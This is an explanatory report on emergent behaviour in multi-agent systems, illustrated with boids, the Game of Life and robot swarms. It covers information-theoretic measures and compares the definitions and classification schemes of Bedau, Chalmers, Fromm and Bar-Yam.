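# Emergent behaviour in multi-agent systems: how it is identified, classified, measured and managed

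## What is emergent behaviour, and what do researchers try to do with it?

Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that arises from interactions among the members and that no member shows, or has a plan for, on its own. Standard examples are flocks of birds, ant trails between nest and food, and traffic jams. Researchers still dispute the exact definition, but most would accept these examples.

Much of the research concerns multi-agent systems, in which agents choose their own actions and interact with one another and with an environment. The agents may be robots, simulated animals or computer programs. Abbas, Shaheen and Amin (2015), in *Organization of Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish two ways of building such a system. A designer can specify only each agent's local behaviour and let the function of the whole emerge from the agents' interactions, or can also set roles and coordination rules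 for the group. The first approach is risky because the designer cannot easily tell from the individual rules what the group will do. Axelsson (2022) points out that engineers build a system to get certain behaviour from the whole, but also need to prevent other behaviour.

### Boids: a flock from three rules

The example that recurs throughout this literature comes from computer animation. Drawing the path of every bird in a flock by hand is slow, and the birds tend to collide. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, instead programmed the behaviour of a single simulated bird, a "boid", and ran many copies together. Each boid follows three rules:

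- **Avoidance:** steer away from flockmates that are too close.
- **Alignment:** match the heading and speed of nearby flockmates.
- **Aggregation:** steer towards the centre of the nearby flockmates.

The names vary. Reynolds wrote of collision avoidance, velocity matching and flock centering, and other authors write of separation, alignment and cohesion.

The rules often conflict. Suppose a boid is flying east. One neighbour is close by, straight ahead, and another is further off, ahead and to the left. Both are flying north. Aggregation draws the boid forward and a little to the left, alignment turns it north, and avoidance pushes it back from the near neighbour. Reynolds first took a weighted average of the accelerations from each rule. This worked tolerably in ordinary flight but badly in emergencies, because two urgent manoeuvres in opposite directions cancelled out and the boid flew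 straight into the obstacle. In the later version, each boid has a fixed limit on its total acceleration. The program allocates acceleration to the most urgent rule first, normally avoidance, and the other rules get whatever remains.

Each boid responds only to flockmates within a certain radius, and more weakly the further away they are. In an early version, every boid steered towards the centre of the entire flock, so a widely scattered flock rushed to a single point all at once. Reynolds concluded that motion people recognise as flocking depends on each boid having a limited, local view. This also explains how a flock can divide around a pillar, because a boid that stays close to its neighbours does not respond when the rest of the flock turns the other way.

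Boids released near one another soon head in roughly the same direction at roughly the same speed, and they turn together. Small flocks merge into larger ones. There is no leader, and no line of the program describes a flock. The simulation is deterministic, so the same starting positions always produce the same flight, but Reynolds still could not predict how a run would go. He reported "many unexpected, pleasant surprises", and some unwelcome ones as deadlines approached.

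A flock can be described at two levels. The micro level consists of the states of the individual agents. *Reconciling emergences* (2020) represents each boid with three numbers, two for its position in the plane and one for its heading. *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2023) uses four, two for position and two for velocity, so a flock of ten needs forty numbers. The macro level is the state of the group as a whole. Researchers usually study it through a macro variable, a quantity computed from all the agents' states. The flock's centre of mass, for example, takes only two numbers however many boids there are. It leaves out much of the micro-level detail, so a tight ring of boids and a loose cloud can have the same centre of mass. The choice of macro variable therefore partly determines what an observer finds at the macro level.

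Small changes to the rules individuals follow can greatly change how the group behaves. In *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) simulated ten boids on a square 200 units wide whose opposite edges join up. Each boid responded to neighbours within 20 units. They held the strength of aggregation at 0.15 and of alignment at 0.25, and varied only avoidance. With avoidance at zero, the boids rotated rigidly around a common centre, as some fish do. At 0.1, they moved like birds circling a nest, staying together but constantly changing formation. At 0.2, they scattered, and their motion looked almost random.

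### Emergence is not the same as self-organisation

De Wolf and Holvoet (2005), in *Emergence Versus Self-Organisation*, argue that "emergence" and "self-organisation" should not be used interchangeably, as they often are in writing on multi-agent systems. Their working definitions are still in use. They say a system shows emergence when interactions at the micro level produce, over time, coherent macro-level patterns or properties that are novel with respect to the individual parts. "Novel" here means only that no agent contains an explicit representation of the global behaviour. Someone who studied the agents interacting in their setting could still explain it.

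De Wolf and Holvoet define self-organisation as an adaptive process in which a system acquires and maintains structure without external control. The system can take in data from outside, but not instructions. A computer is self-organising in this sense if it configures itself when someone plugs in a new device, but not if the user has to install the drivers.

An ordinary flock of boids meets both definitions. It becomes orderly from random headings without anyone steering it, and no boid contains a representation of the whole flock. Whether behaviour counts as self-organised also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. In Reynolds's program, for example, an animator can give all the boids a common target to fly towards. If the animator's script lies outside the system, the flock's shared direction is no longer self-organised, although its spacing still is.

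According to De Wolf and Holvoet, self-organisation and emergence can also occur without each other. Self-organisation occurs without emergence when every agent has a model of the global behaviour that the group is to achieve. For example, a dozen robots might each store a plan of a circle and negotiate who stands where. Order increases without outside direction, but the circle isn't novel because every robot had the plan from the start. The same holds if one agent keeps the plan and directs the others, even if the group chooses and replaces that agent itself.

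De Wolf and Holvoet give the volume of a gas as an example of emergence without self-organisation. The volume results from attraction and repulsion between particles, and they count it as a property of the whole. The gas does not self-organise because it is in a stationary state, in which particles change places but the amount of structure stays the same. This example is less convincing than the robots. De Wolf and Holvoet's definition requires emergent properties to arise dynamically, and they describe these properties as new behaviour that becomes possible at some point in time. A gas that has always been in the same state fits that description only loosely.

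Other researchers hold that emergence always implies self-organisation. Di Marzo Serugendo, Gleizes and Karageorgos (2005), in *Self-organization in multi-agent systems*, reported the conclusions of a working group that spent 18 months on these terms. The group reasoned that an emergent phenomenon needs a process to produce and sustain it within a narrow range between too much order and too little, and that systems in that range can organise themselves. It also held that emergence requires an observer who can recognise the phenomenon as emergent, a condition missing from De Wolf and Holvoet's definition.

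The two papers do agree that self-organisation can occur without emergence. This matters more in practice than how a gas is classified, because it means a rise in order is not enough to establish emergence. The robots with the stored plan would show the same rise in order as a group with no plan.

### Four tasks

Research on emergent behaviour can be sorted by what it tries to do. In *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) name four tasks and compare 20 entries from the literature, including their own study, in a table with a column for each task. The counts below show the number of ticks in each column.

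| Task | Question | Asked of a flock of boids | Entries ticked, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Is emergent behaviour there? | Are these boids flocking, or merely close together? | 15 |
| Classification | Which kind is it? | Is flocking the same kind of emergence as an ant trail? | 4 |
| Measurement | How much is there? | Is the flock more emergent at one setting of avoidance than at another? | 11 |
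| Management | How can one get it, or avoid it? | Which setting keeps the flock together without collisions? | 3 |

Chen and colleagues cite a systematic review for this fourfold division. *Emergence phenomena in self-organizing systems* (Kalantari, Nazemi and Masoumi, 2020) examined 180 papers, guided by nine research questions. Its abstract gives a longer list of aims: to identify, measure, validate, predict, model, simulate and control emergence. The fourfold division condenses this list, widens "control" to "management" and adds classification as a separate task.

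The works that Chen and colleagues discuss illustrate each task. For identification, Sharma and co-authors (2022) turned the movements of agents hunting for targets into heat maps over space and time, then used clustering to pick out distinct patterns of behaviour. Reynolds's much simpler approach had relied mainly on viewers recognising a flock at once in the animations, though he also reported some agreement with statistics of natural flocks. For classification, Singh and co-authors (2017) simulated swarms of unmanned aircraft and sorted their behaviours by an existing taxonomy.

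In their own study, Chen and colleagues mainly measured emergent behaviour. They trained three simulated agents to push a box together and calculated how much each agent's action would change if another agent's state changed slightly. They added up these dependencies to place each agent in a hierarchy, which shifted during the task. As an example of managing emergent behaviour, they cite Kalantari, Nazemi and Masoumi (2021), who studied a simulated swarm of NASA spacecraft. A feedback loop monitors the swarm's disorder while it operates and adjusts the swarm's parameters in response.

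Judging by the table, researchers do far more to identify and measure emergence than to classify or manage it, but the table is weak evidence. Chen and colleagues chose the entries as background for a study of hierarchy in one box-pushing task and did not try to cover the whole field. Several entries combine two or three publications. Four have slashes instead of ticks, and a fifth has a tick only in an extra column for hierarchy. Some ticks are also questionable. For example, the paper's text describes work by Grupen and co-authors (2022) as classification and measurement, but the table lists it under identification and measurement.

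All three entries with a tick for management also have one for measurement. This pattern is easier to trust because anyone who wants to steer a swarm while it runs needs some quantity to steer by.

### Entropy and mutual information

Many of the proposed quantities come from information theory, which began with Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Two of its measures, entropy and mutual information, underlie most of the others.

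Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable's value, in bits. An outcome with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of information, so rare outcomes carry more than common ones. Entropy is the average over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

If a boid flies north half the time, east a quarter of the time, and south and west an eighth of the time each, these headings carry 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits respectively. The entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits. If all four headings were equally likely, it would be 2 bits, the maximum for four outcomes. If the boid always flew north, it would be zero. Because low entropy corresponds to order, researchers use entropy to track whether a group is becoming more organised. Entropy doesn't measure where the order came from, so a flock that aligned itself can have the same entropy as one that follows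 an animator's script.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, also in bits. One way to calculate it is to add the entropies of the two variables and subtract their joint entropy, the entropy of the pair taken together:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

Suppose two boids, A and B, can fly only east or west. Each flies east half the time, so each has an entropy of 1 bit. Three quarters of the time they fly the same way. The pair has four possible states: both east (probability ⅜), both west (⅜), and the two mixed cases (⅛ each). The joint entropy is about 1.81 bits, so the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1.81 = 0.19 bits. Knowing B's direction cuts the uncertainty about A's from 1 bit to 0.81. The reduction is small because even unrelated boids would fly the same way half the time.

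Mutual information measures any dependence between the headings of A and B, not only similarity. It would be 1 bit if they always flew the same way and zero if they flew independently. It would also be 1 bit if they always flew in opposite directions, because anyone who saw one heading would still know the other.

The two variables can also be measured at different times. The mutual information between a flock's centre of mass now and its centre of mass a second later measures how well the present position predicts the next one. Such prediction does not establish causation. Sas and colleagues caution that information measures capture statistical dependence but do not identify the mechanism behind it. For example, two boids that both follow a third will share information even if neither responds to the other.

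## What makes a behaviour count as emergent?

De Wolf and Holvoet count a group's behaviour as emergent when no agent holds a representation of it. This excludes the robots that each store a plan of a circle, but it doesn't explain what makes a flock more than its boids. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, starts from the idea that emergent phenomena seem both to arise from underlying processes and to be somehow autonomous from them. But if a flock consists only of boids following three rules, it is hard to see what could be autonomous about it. The main difference between the rival criteria for emergence is the meaning of "autonomous".

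In the loosest sense, a property is emergent if it is of a kind that a whole can have but its parts cannot. Bedau (2002), in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, calls this nominal emergence. A cup of water is fluid but no single molecule is, and a circle has a shape but its points have none. But the circle's shape follows directly from the fact that all its points lie at the same distance from a centre, and philosophers call such properties "resultant" rather than emergent. Chalmers (2002) notes in *Varieties of Emergence* that file cabinets and decks of cards also have many properties that their parts lack. Most writers therefore want a narrower definition.

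### Underivable except by simulation

Bedau's own proposal is weak emergence. A macro-level state is weakly emergent if it follows from the micro-level rules and starting conditions but can be derived only by simulation, that is, by applying the rules step by step. The simulation has to include any chance events or outside influences that affect the system.

Bedau's main example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on an endless grid of cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive a step earlier, and a living cell survives only if two or three were. One pattern of five living cells, the glider, returns to its original shape every four steps, having moved one cell diagonally. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, expands wildly and scatters debris and gliders. The only known way to find out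 whether it grows for ever is to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps, and everything left except the gliders that have moved away fits into a region of 51 by 109 cells. Bedau concludes that the end of its growth is weakly emergent.

Under a rule that Bedau calls Spreading Life, a dead cell comes alive if at least one neighbour was alive, and living cells never die. A single living cell grows into a square that gains one row or column on every side at each step. After *t* steps the square contains (2*t* + 1)² living cells, so we can work out that it will contain 4,004,001 after 1,000 steps without running them. Because such short-cut derivations always exist for Spreading Life, nothing in it is weakly emergent.

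Bedau says that his definition of weak emergence concerns which derivations exist, not which ones people have found. If someone found a short cut for deriving the halt in the R pentomino's growth, this would show that the halt had never been weakly emergent. Computing speed does not matter either, because even an unimaginably fast calculator would have to go through every step.

This reply makes weak emergence objective but hard to establish. Bedau knows of no proof that the R pentomino lacks a short cut. Conway showed that in the Game of Life gliders can act as signals and clusters of other patterns can act as logic gates, so a large enough pattern can run any computer program. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will halt, so none can determine whether an arbitrary pattern will settle down. A particular pattern could still have a short cut, however. Shalizi's notebook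 entry *Emergent Properties* argues that we can know only that we cannot predict something with our current abilities.

Bedau argues that claims of weak emergence can have good empirical support without a proof. He also describes a slightly weaker notion, which covers properties that we could derive without simulation in principle but have to simulate in practice. Unlike the stricter notion, this one depends on the mathematics currently available, and it is usually all that anyone can show for a flock.

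Weak emergence also covers a lot of uninteresting behaviour. A knife's ability to slice bread may be weakly emergent from the motions of its molecules. Bedau accepts this, and says that scientists still have to pick out the cases worth studying. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, instead tightens the definition by requiring that the macro-level states also be compressible, meaning that they have a description shorter than a full listing. A flock flying in formation would probably qualify, but a scattered crowd of boids would not if nothing shorter than a list of their positions could describe it, even if finding those positions required a simulation.

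### Not deducible even in principle

A phenomenon is strongly emergent, in Chalmers's sense, if nobody could deduce the truths about it from the truths about the lower level, even in principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Emergent Properties*, the philosopher C. D. Broad already held in 1925 that some properties of a whole cannot be deduced from complete knowledge of its parts, studied in isolation or in other wholes. Chalmers also uses "weak emergence" more loosely than Bedau, applying it to anything unexpected given the lower-level principles.

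Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still could not deduce what it is like to see red, and that a world physically identical to ours but without consciousness seems logically possible. He accepts that a person's brain state determines their conscious state, but thinks it does so through an additional basic law of nature that does not follow from physics.

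In the philosopher Timothy O'Connor's version of strong emergence, an emergent property has causal influence that does not come from the combined powers of the parts. Bedau calls this "uncomfortably like magic" and sees no explanation of where the influence would come from. He also finds no use for strong emergence in science, since its defenders kept citing the same papers by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry, which were by then about 25 years old.

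Chalmers's version avoids part of this objection because it doesn't require any new causal influence. On his view, consciousness could arise from brains by a basic law and have no effect on anything physical. The lack of scientific use is harder to answer, because Chalmers finds only one clear case. The idea still has defenders, including Wilson (2024), who argues in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence* that weak and strong emergence are both possible in principle and that strongly emergent free will exists.

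By this criterion, the behaviour of most multi-agent systems is not strongly emergent. A simulated flock's program and starting positions determine everything it does, so its behaviour cannot be strongly emergent. Chalmers says the same of gliders in the Game of Life. He also argues that a being with unlimited reasoning power, given all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness, could deduce the rest of biology and economics. If he is right, the behaviour of a real flock or market is not strongly emergent either, except through the consciousness of its members.

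### Downward causation

Critics who call strong emergence incoherent object mostly to downward causation, the influence of a whole on its parts that no single part accounts for. In one sense, such influence is ordinary, as when a traffic jam slows down a car or a wave moves a grain of sand. In the Game of Life, a pattern called a glider gun sends out a glider every 46 steps. Bedau considers a cell in the gliders' path that is alive for four steps as each glider passes, then dead for 42. The gun causes this cycle, although each change in the cell follows from the states of its neighbours.

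Bedau discusses three worries about downward causation, all of which the philosopher Jaegwon Kim has raised. It seems circular if the parts produce the whole and the whole alters the parts. It might also have to break the laws that govern the parts. And if the parts already have sufficient causes at their own level, the whole seems to add no causal influence.

Bedau answers all three for weak emergence. The gun affects the cell after the gun's own cells have produced it, so the causation is not circular. The gun's influence consists of the influences of its cells, so it neither breaks the laws that govern them nor competes with them.

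This could make the whole look like a convenient label. Bedau replies with the example of a transit strike that puts so many cars on the road that everyone in an office arrives late. One could trace the history of every car that blocked another, but those histories would not explain why other cars would have caused the same jam, as the density of traffic does. Some researchers have tried to measure this kind of advantage by testing whether the state of the group predicts more than the states of its members.

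Bedau's answers don't help defend the kind of strong emergence in which the whole has additional powers. Chalmers accepts that, in this kind, the laws for the parts would be incomplete, and nature would need additional laws specifying the consequences of certain large-scale configurations. He sees nothing incoherent in this, and suggests that measurement in quantum mechanics might be an example on some interpretations. The charge of incoherence is therefore weaker than the complaint about evidence, since Chalmers knows of no compelling evidence that any such laws exist.

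### Surprise to someone who knows the design

Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère (1999), in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, set the metaphysics aside. They wanted a practical test that would stop researchers from applying the word "emergent" to anything unexpected. They took as their model Alan Turing's test for intelligence, which relies on a person's judgment instead of a definition. Their test has three conditions:

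- **Design:** the designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its components in one language.
- **Observation:** an observer who fully knows the design describes the global behaviour in a different language.
- **Surprise:** the link between the two is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

They applied the test to four systems. Simulated wasps that place bricks according to the bricks around them passed because they build strikingly realistic nests. Langton's ant also passed. It walks on a grid, turning right on white cells and left on black ones, and flips the colour of each cell it lands on. It eventually builds a repeating "highway" that extends in one direction. A robot that avoids obstacles and seeks walls failed. It follows walls without any rule for doing so, but an observer can easily deduce this from its two simpler behaviours.

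The fourth system was Reynolds's flock. Ronald and colleagues wrote that it was a clear case of emergence when Reynolds first reported it in 1987, but that one could now deny this because computer animation had made the technique so familiar. This is also the main objection to the test, since it implies that flocking can stop being emergent because the audience has changed, even though the program has not.

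The test provides a partial reply, because it depends on how long the surprise lasts under reflection. *Surprise versus unsurprise* (Ronald and Sipper, 2001) illustrates this with an imaginary cleaning robot whose control system an engineer has evolved by simulated natural selection. The robot picks up 72% of the rubbish it finds, but the engineer cannot fully explain how and is surprised again each time they think hard about it. Ronald and Sipper accept that even this surprise may fade after years of experience. The test is therefore better at identifying systems that engineers do not yet understand, and should examine closely before use, than at sorting systems into permanent kinds.

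In notes from 1990 included in *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers called emergence "a psychological property" that depends partly on what interests an observer and what they find hard to deduce. He came closer to describing the system itself when he required simple mechanisms, combined in simple ways, to produce complex and interesting behaviour. This excludes an ordinary business program, because the programmer built in its complexity. But deciding what counts as "simple" or "interesting" still requires judgment.

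### Visible only from a wide enough view

An observer can matter to emergence without being surprised. In *Detection and emergence*, Bonabeau and Dessalles (1997) reconcile two earlier definitions by treating both as cases of detection. Their single definition draws on detection and complexity, and makes the observer's role explicit.

*Emergence is coupled to scope, not level* (Ryan, 2006) defines a property as emergent if it is present in a macro-level description but absent from the micro-level one. The macro-level description has a wider scope than the micro-level one, a coarser resolution, or both. Scope is the set of components the observer includes, and resolution is the finest difference the observer can distinguish.

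Ryan calls a property weakly emergent if it appears only because a system is viewed at a lower resolution, and describes it as "a limitation of the observer, not a property of the system". For example, 400 drones may look like a bird in a blurred photograph, but anyone with a sharp photograph of the same drones can blur it and find the bird. A property can be genuinely new when two views differ in scope, meaning how much of the system they cover. A Möbius strip, a band joined into a loop with a half twist, has only one side, but any shorter piece cut from it has two.

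Ryan and Bedau classify the R pentomino differently, though they could agree on how it behaves. Ryan treats the need to simulate it as another limit on what observers can work out. Bedau considers that need a fact about the system, because it would constrain any possible observer.

Widening the scope could make the file cabinets and decks of cards count as emergent again, so Ryan also requires a pattern that relates the components to one another. This rules out properties of independent components, as well as sums and averages. A flock's formation can be emergent because it depends on where the birds are relative to one another, whereas its centre of mass is only an average of their positions. The observer still chooses the boundary, but once it is drawn, whether the property is present is a matter of fact.

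### Six agents on a circle

Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, argue that fixing scope and resolution is not enough. Their framework first describes how an observer gets from raw data to a named group behaviour:

1. The **data** are the paths of all the agents.
2. The observer processes the data into **information**, such as average speed or centre of mass.
3. For each behaviour, the observer selects the relevant items of information, called **markers**.
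4. If the markers fall within a specified range, the group is showing that **behaviour**.

The example has six agents spaced 60 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1, all moving round it at speed 1. (The printed formula puts them 30 degrees apart, which would fill only half the circle and contradict the stated results.) The agents' centre of mass stays at the centre of the circle.

Vega and Nowzari test for three behaviours. For milling, they use speed and "circliness". Circliness is the difference between the agents' largest and smallest distances from the centre of mass, divided by the smallest. If six agents are all at distance 1, circliness is (1 − 1)/1 = 0, which means they form a perfect circle.

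The aggregation score is 1 minus the ratio of the agents' total body area to the area of the smallest convex shape around them. A tightly packed group would score 0. Here the shape is a hexagon with an area of about 2.6. If each body has a radius of 0.05, the six bodies cover about 0.047, and the score is 0.98.

The diffusion score measures how evenly the agents are spaced. It is calculated as 1 − e^(s/d), where *d* is the average distance to the nearest neighbour and *s* is the standard deviation of those distances. When every agent's nearest neighbour is at distance 1, *s* is 0 and the score is 1 − e⁰ = 0.

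| Behaviour | Required | Value | Present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milling | Speed above 0, circliness 0 | 1 and 0 | Yes |
| Aggregation | Compactness score 0 | 0.98 | No |
| Diffusion | Spacing score 0 | 0 | Yes |

The group is milling and diffusing at the same time. Behaviours can also appear and disappear. In a simulation that started from random positions, milling began only after about 100 seconds.

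None of this determines whether the milling is emergent. Vega and Nowzari describe four systems that could all produce the same circle:

- **A rigid object.** The six "agents" are parts of one rotating thing, like ducks on a merry-go-round. There is no emergence because there is only one object.
- **Drifting objects.** Outside forces carry six separate objects round, and none responds to the others. Vega and Nowzari call this nominal emergence.
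- **Reactive agents.** Each agent moves forward at constant speed and has a sensor that detects only whether another agent is in a cone ahead of it. It turns as sharply as it can one way if so, and the other way if not. Under the right conditions the group forms a circle, which they call weak emergence.
- **Agents designed to form a circle.** Each agent uses its position relative to a target and to its neighbours to circle the target at the right spacing. This is also weak emergence in their scheme.

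Unlike Bedau, they define nominal emergence by the absence of feedback between agents and weak emergence by its presence. If an engineer can prove that the controller always produces the designed circle, the proof is a short-cut derivation, so the circle is not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, even if there is feedback between the agents.

### Is emergence subjective?

Vega and Nowzari conclude that emergence is subjective, because its type depends entirely on what the observer perceives and knows. They propose that if a behaviour arises through one type of emergence, another system could produce the same observable behaviour through the next simpler type. They illustrate this but do not prove it in general. It is easy to see for the reactive agents, because someone could record the six paths and have six blind machines replay them.

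The examples support only the conclusion that the agents' paths alone do not determine the type of emergence. There can still be a right answer, because whether the six agents are joined together, drift in a current or sense one another is a fact about them. Two observers who disagree about the type would agree if they both knew that fact. Vega and Nowzari's own definitions refer mainly to how the agents work, not to what anyone believes about them. They also point out that systems that look alike can behave very differently when disturbed. If an experimenter held one reactive agent still, the others might change course, whereas machines replaying a recording would not.

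They are right that scope and resolution are not enough to identify the process. An observer who sees six separate objects at a fixed resolution cannot tell whether they are drifting objects or reactive agents without also knowing the mechanism. But they also say that objective discussion is possible once the observer's vantage point and knowledge are explicit, which is close to the view they set out to challenge. Fromm, in *Ten Questions about Emergence*, goes further and doubts that a definition needs an observer at all, looking instead to feedback loops and causal relationships across levels.

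The observer still has to choose where the system ends, which markers matter and how close to a perfect circle the motion must be to count as milling. Surprise is more subjective, because two people with the same information can differ in how obvious they find its consequences.

Vega and Nowzari also compare three cases: more than 75,000 rubber ducks floating down a river in a Chicago charity race, a light show in which drones form the picture of a bird, and a flock of starlings. All three show a recognisable group pattern. Most people call the starlings a swarm but not the ducks. Vega and Nowzari report that engineers tend to call the drones a swarm and biologists tend not to. Their own checklist requires that the agents in a swarm sense and act for themselves and that they have no leader or outside control. The ducks and the drones meet neither condition.

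The duck race fits the scheme less neatly than the paper suggests. The paper classifies the race as nominal emergence because there is no feedback, yet its checklist credits the ducks with local interactions, and ducks do bump into one another. If weak emergence requires only that one agent's motion depends on the others, as in the paper's formal definition, the race counts as weak emergence.

The table below applies the four criteria to these cases. The answers are this report's own, and they assume that the drones follow flight paths computed in advance.

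| Criterion | Rubber ducks | Drone light show | Starling flock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivable only by simulation (Bedau) | Not the general drift downstream; probably the exact arrangement after many collisions | No, the flight plan already gives every position | Probably, as no short cut is known |
| Not deducible even in principle (Chalmers) | No | No | No, leaving aside any consciousness in the birds |
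| Lasting surprise to someone who knows the design (Ronald and colleagues) | No, the current is an obvious explanation | No, the designer specified the picture | Outside the test, which covers only artificial systems; simulated flocks counted as emergent in 1987 but arguably no longer pass |
| Present only at a wider scope (Ryan) | Unclear, as it depends on whether a shared current counts as relating the ducks to one another | Yes, no single drone forms a bird | Yes, no single starling has a formation |

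## What kinds of emergence have been distinguished?

Most schemes for classifying emergent behaviour use the terms "weak" and "strong", but not all define them the same way. Bedau calls behaviour weakly emergent if it can be derived only by simulation, and Chalmers calls it strongly emergent if it cannot be deduced even in principle. Other researchers base the distinction on feedback, on constraints on the whole, or on how well engineers can predict the result. Market pricing is therefore weakly emergent in one scheme and strongly emergent in another.

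### Feedback: Fromm's four types

Fromm's often-cited scheme, from *Types and Forms of Emergence* (2005), sorts emergence by what influences the agents: only their design, one another, or the group as a whole. There are four types, and the first three have two subtypes each.

**Type I (simple) emergence** has no feedback from the whole to its parts. In Type Ia, a designer gives every part a fixed role, as in a clock or a computer program. Fromm writes that each part behaves independently of the others' states. This is hard to take literally, since a gear turns only when its neighbour does, though its role never changes. Such systems are brittle because one defect can stop the whole machine if there are no spare parts.

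Type Ib covers unplanned properties of many similar, loosely connected parts, such as the pressure of a gas or the slope of a sand pile. The property must depend on how the parts relate to one another. The slope counts because a single grain has no slope, but an average salary doesn't because each person already has a salary. The parts can affect one another directly, as when one falling grain dislodges the next and starts an avalanche.

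**Type II, weak emergence,** adds feedback from the group to its members, whose interactions produce a pattern that then changes what they do. This can happen directly, as in a flock, or through the environment, as when ants follow a scent trail that other ants left. In Type IIa the feedback is negative, meaning it counteracts change and keeps the pattern stable. Fromm's examples include flocks, foraging ants, Wikipedia and market prices. A high price reduces demand and attracts supply, which brings the price down again.

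In Type IIb the feedback is positive, so it amplifies change. In a fad, for example, people buy a product because others are buying it. Fromm also lists stock market bubbles, sudden social unrest, the growth of slums, and the QWERTY keyboard, whose small early lead grew until it dominated the market.

**Type III, multiple emergence,** involves several kinds of feedback at once. Type IIIa combines positive and negative feedback, often with positive feedback acting over short distances and negative feedback over long ones. In one model of animal coat patterns, a chemical activator promotes its own production and that of an inhibitor, which spreads faster. The activator has the stronger effect nearby and the inhibitor farther away, which produces spots or stripes. Fromm also puts gliders from the Game of Life in Type IIIa.

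Type IIIb, adaptive emergence, occurs in evolving systems when a long-standing barrier to change gives way. A mass extinction, for example, can allow new forms of life to evolve. Fromm thinks scientific revolutions work similarly, with an established theory as the barrier.

**Type IV, strong emergence,** is the appearance of a new kind of evolving system with its own code. Fromm's two main examples are life, which uses the genetic code, and culture, which uses language. The argument is that there are too many combinations for the laws governing the parts to determine the whole. Proteins are chains built from 20 kinds of amino acid, so a chain of 93 amino acids has about 10¹²¹ possible sequences. Fromm compares such numbers with 10¹²⁰, a rough estimate of how many bits the universe could have processed in its history.

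This argument doesn't establish strong emergence in Chalmers's sense, because it is about the limits of what a computer inside our universe could work out, while Chalmers's definition is about what a being with unlimited reasoning power could deduce.

Fromm says that sorting by the agents' roles or by predictability, instead of by feedback, would give the same four types. Roles are fixed in Type I, flexible in Type II, and appear and disappear in Type III, while Type IV adds a new set of roles. Behaviour is predictable in Type I, predictable in principle but not in every detail in Type II, chaotic or unpredictable in Type III, and unpredictable in principle in Type IV.

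These orderings don't always agree. The Game of Life is deterministic, so running its rules gives every later state exactly, yet Fromm puts its patterns in Type III. An avalanche belongs to Type I, but its size can be very hard to predict.

It can also be unclear whether a group influences its members or the members only influence one another. Fromm treats flocks as Type II because birds steer towards the perceived centre of the flock. But Reynolds's boids respond only to nearby flockmates, so one could equally describe their steering as feedback between individuals, which Fromm allows in Type Ib. The ants are a clearer case of Type II because their trail exists outside any individual ant.

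### Constraint: Bar-Yam's types

Bar-Yam (2004), in *A Mathematical Theory of Strong Emergence Using Multiscale Variety*, asks what someone would have to observe in order to find a property of the whole. There are again four types:

- **Type 0** compares the whole with its parts in isolation. A list of a system's atoms leaves out most of its properties, because the same atoms can be arranged in many ways.
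- **Type 1, weak emergence,** covers properties that follow from the parts, their positions and their interactions, even if extracting them takes a great deal of work.
- **Type 2, strong emergence,** is a constraint on the whole that does not apply to any smaller set of its parts.
- **Type 3, also strong,** depends on the system's relation to its environment. A key can open a door only because of the shape of the lock.

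Bar-Yam's main example of type 2 is a parity rule, which requires a string of bits to have an odd number of ones. Suppose three robots each have a lamp, and the number of lit lamps must always be odd. Then either one lamp is lit, which can happen in three ways, or all three are. If these four states are equally common, each lamp is on half the time, and any two lamps show all four combinations of on and off equally often. Someone who watched only one or two robots would therefore never discover the rule, even though it determines the third lamp once the other two are set.

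A single snapshot of all three robots would not reveal the rule either, since one lit lamp could also occur without a rule. Bar-Yam therefore attributes the emergent property to the whole set of states the group can be in. The rule also affects how the group responds to interference, because an outsider could switch any two lamps together but not just one.

Bar-Yam finds similar constraints in social life, including a fixed budget, the number of players on a team, and the need for someone to take out the rubbish. The budget is a less clean example because, as Bar-Yam acknowledges, the constraint also shows up in parts of the group. Suppose four departments each gain or lose one unit of funding, and the changes must cancel out. There are six ways to do this, and any given pair of departments moves in the same direction in only two of them. Without the constraint, they would do so half the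 time. Someone who watched two departments for long enough could therefore notice that the changes were not independent.

The parity rule may not be missing from the parts, since one robot could look at the other two and set its own lamp accordingly, which would put the rule in that robot's program. Bar-Yam points out that ordinary physical interactions involve pairs, that the parity rule cannot be broken down into rules about pairs, and that the environment can impose such a rule by selecting which states are allowed. That is a good reply for particles, but a robot's program can take any number of inputs. For multi-agent systems, Bar-Yam's type 2 describes what an observer can learn from the parts' states more than how the system works. Fromm calls this notion of strong emergence "a bit idiosyncratic".

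### Predictability: from simple to "spooky"

Systems engineers often care less about feedback than about whether they will be caught out. Adcock, Jackson and colleagues, in *Emergence*, an entry in a handbook of systems engineering, describe a three-step scale by Scott Page:

- **Simple emergence** is predictable from the parts and how they fit together. An aircraft's controlled flight is an example.
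- **Weak emergence** is expected, and engineers want it or at least allow for it. They cannot predict how much of it there will be from the components alone.
- **Strong emergence** is unexpected. It comes to light only in a simulation, in a test or, worst of all, in use.

Adcock and colleagues give the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada as their example of strong emergence. They attribute the cascade of shutdowns to the system's design. The blackout would not be strongly emergent by Chalmers's definition, because investigators could explain it afterwards.

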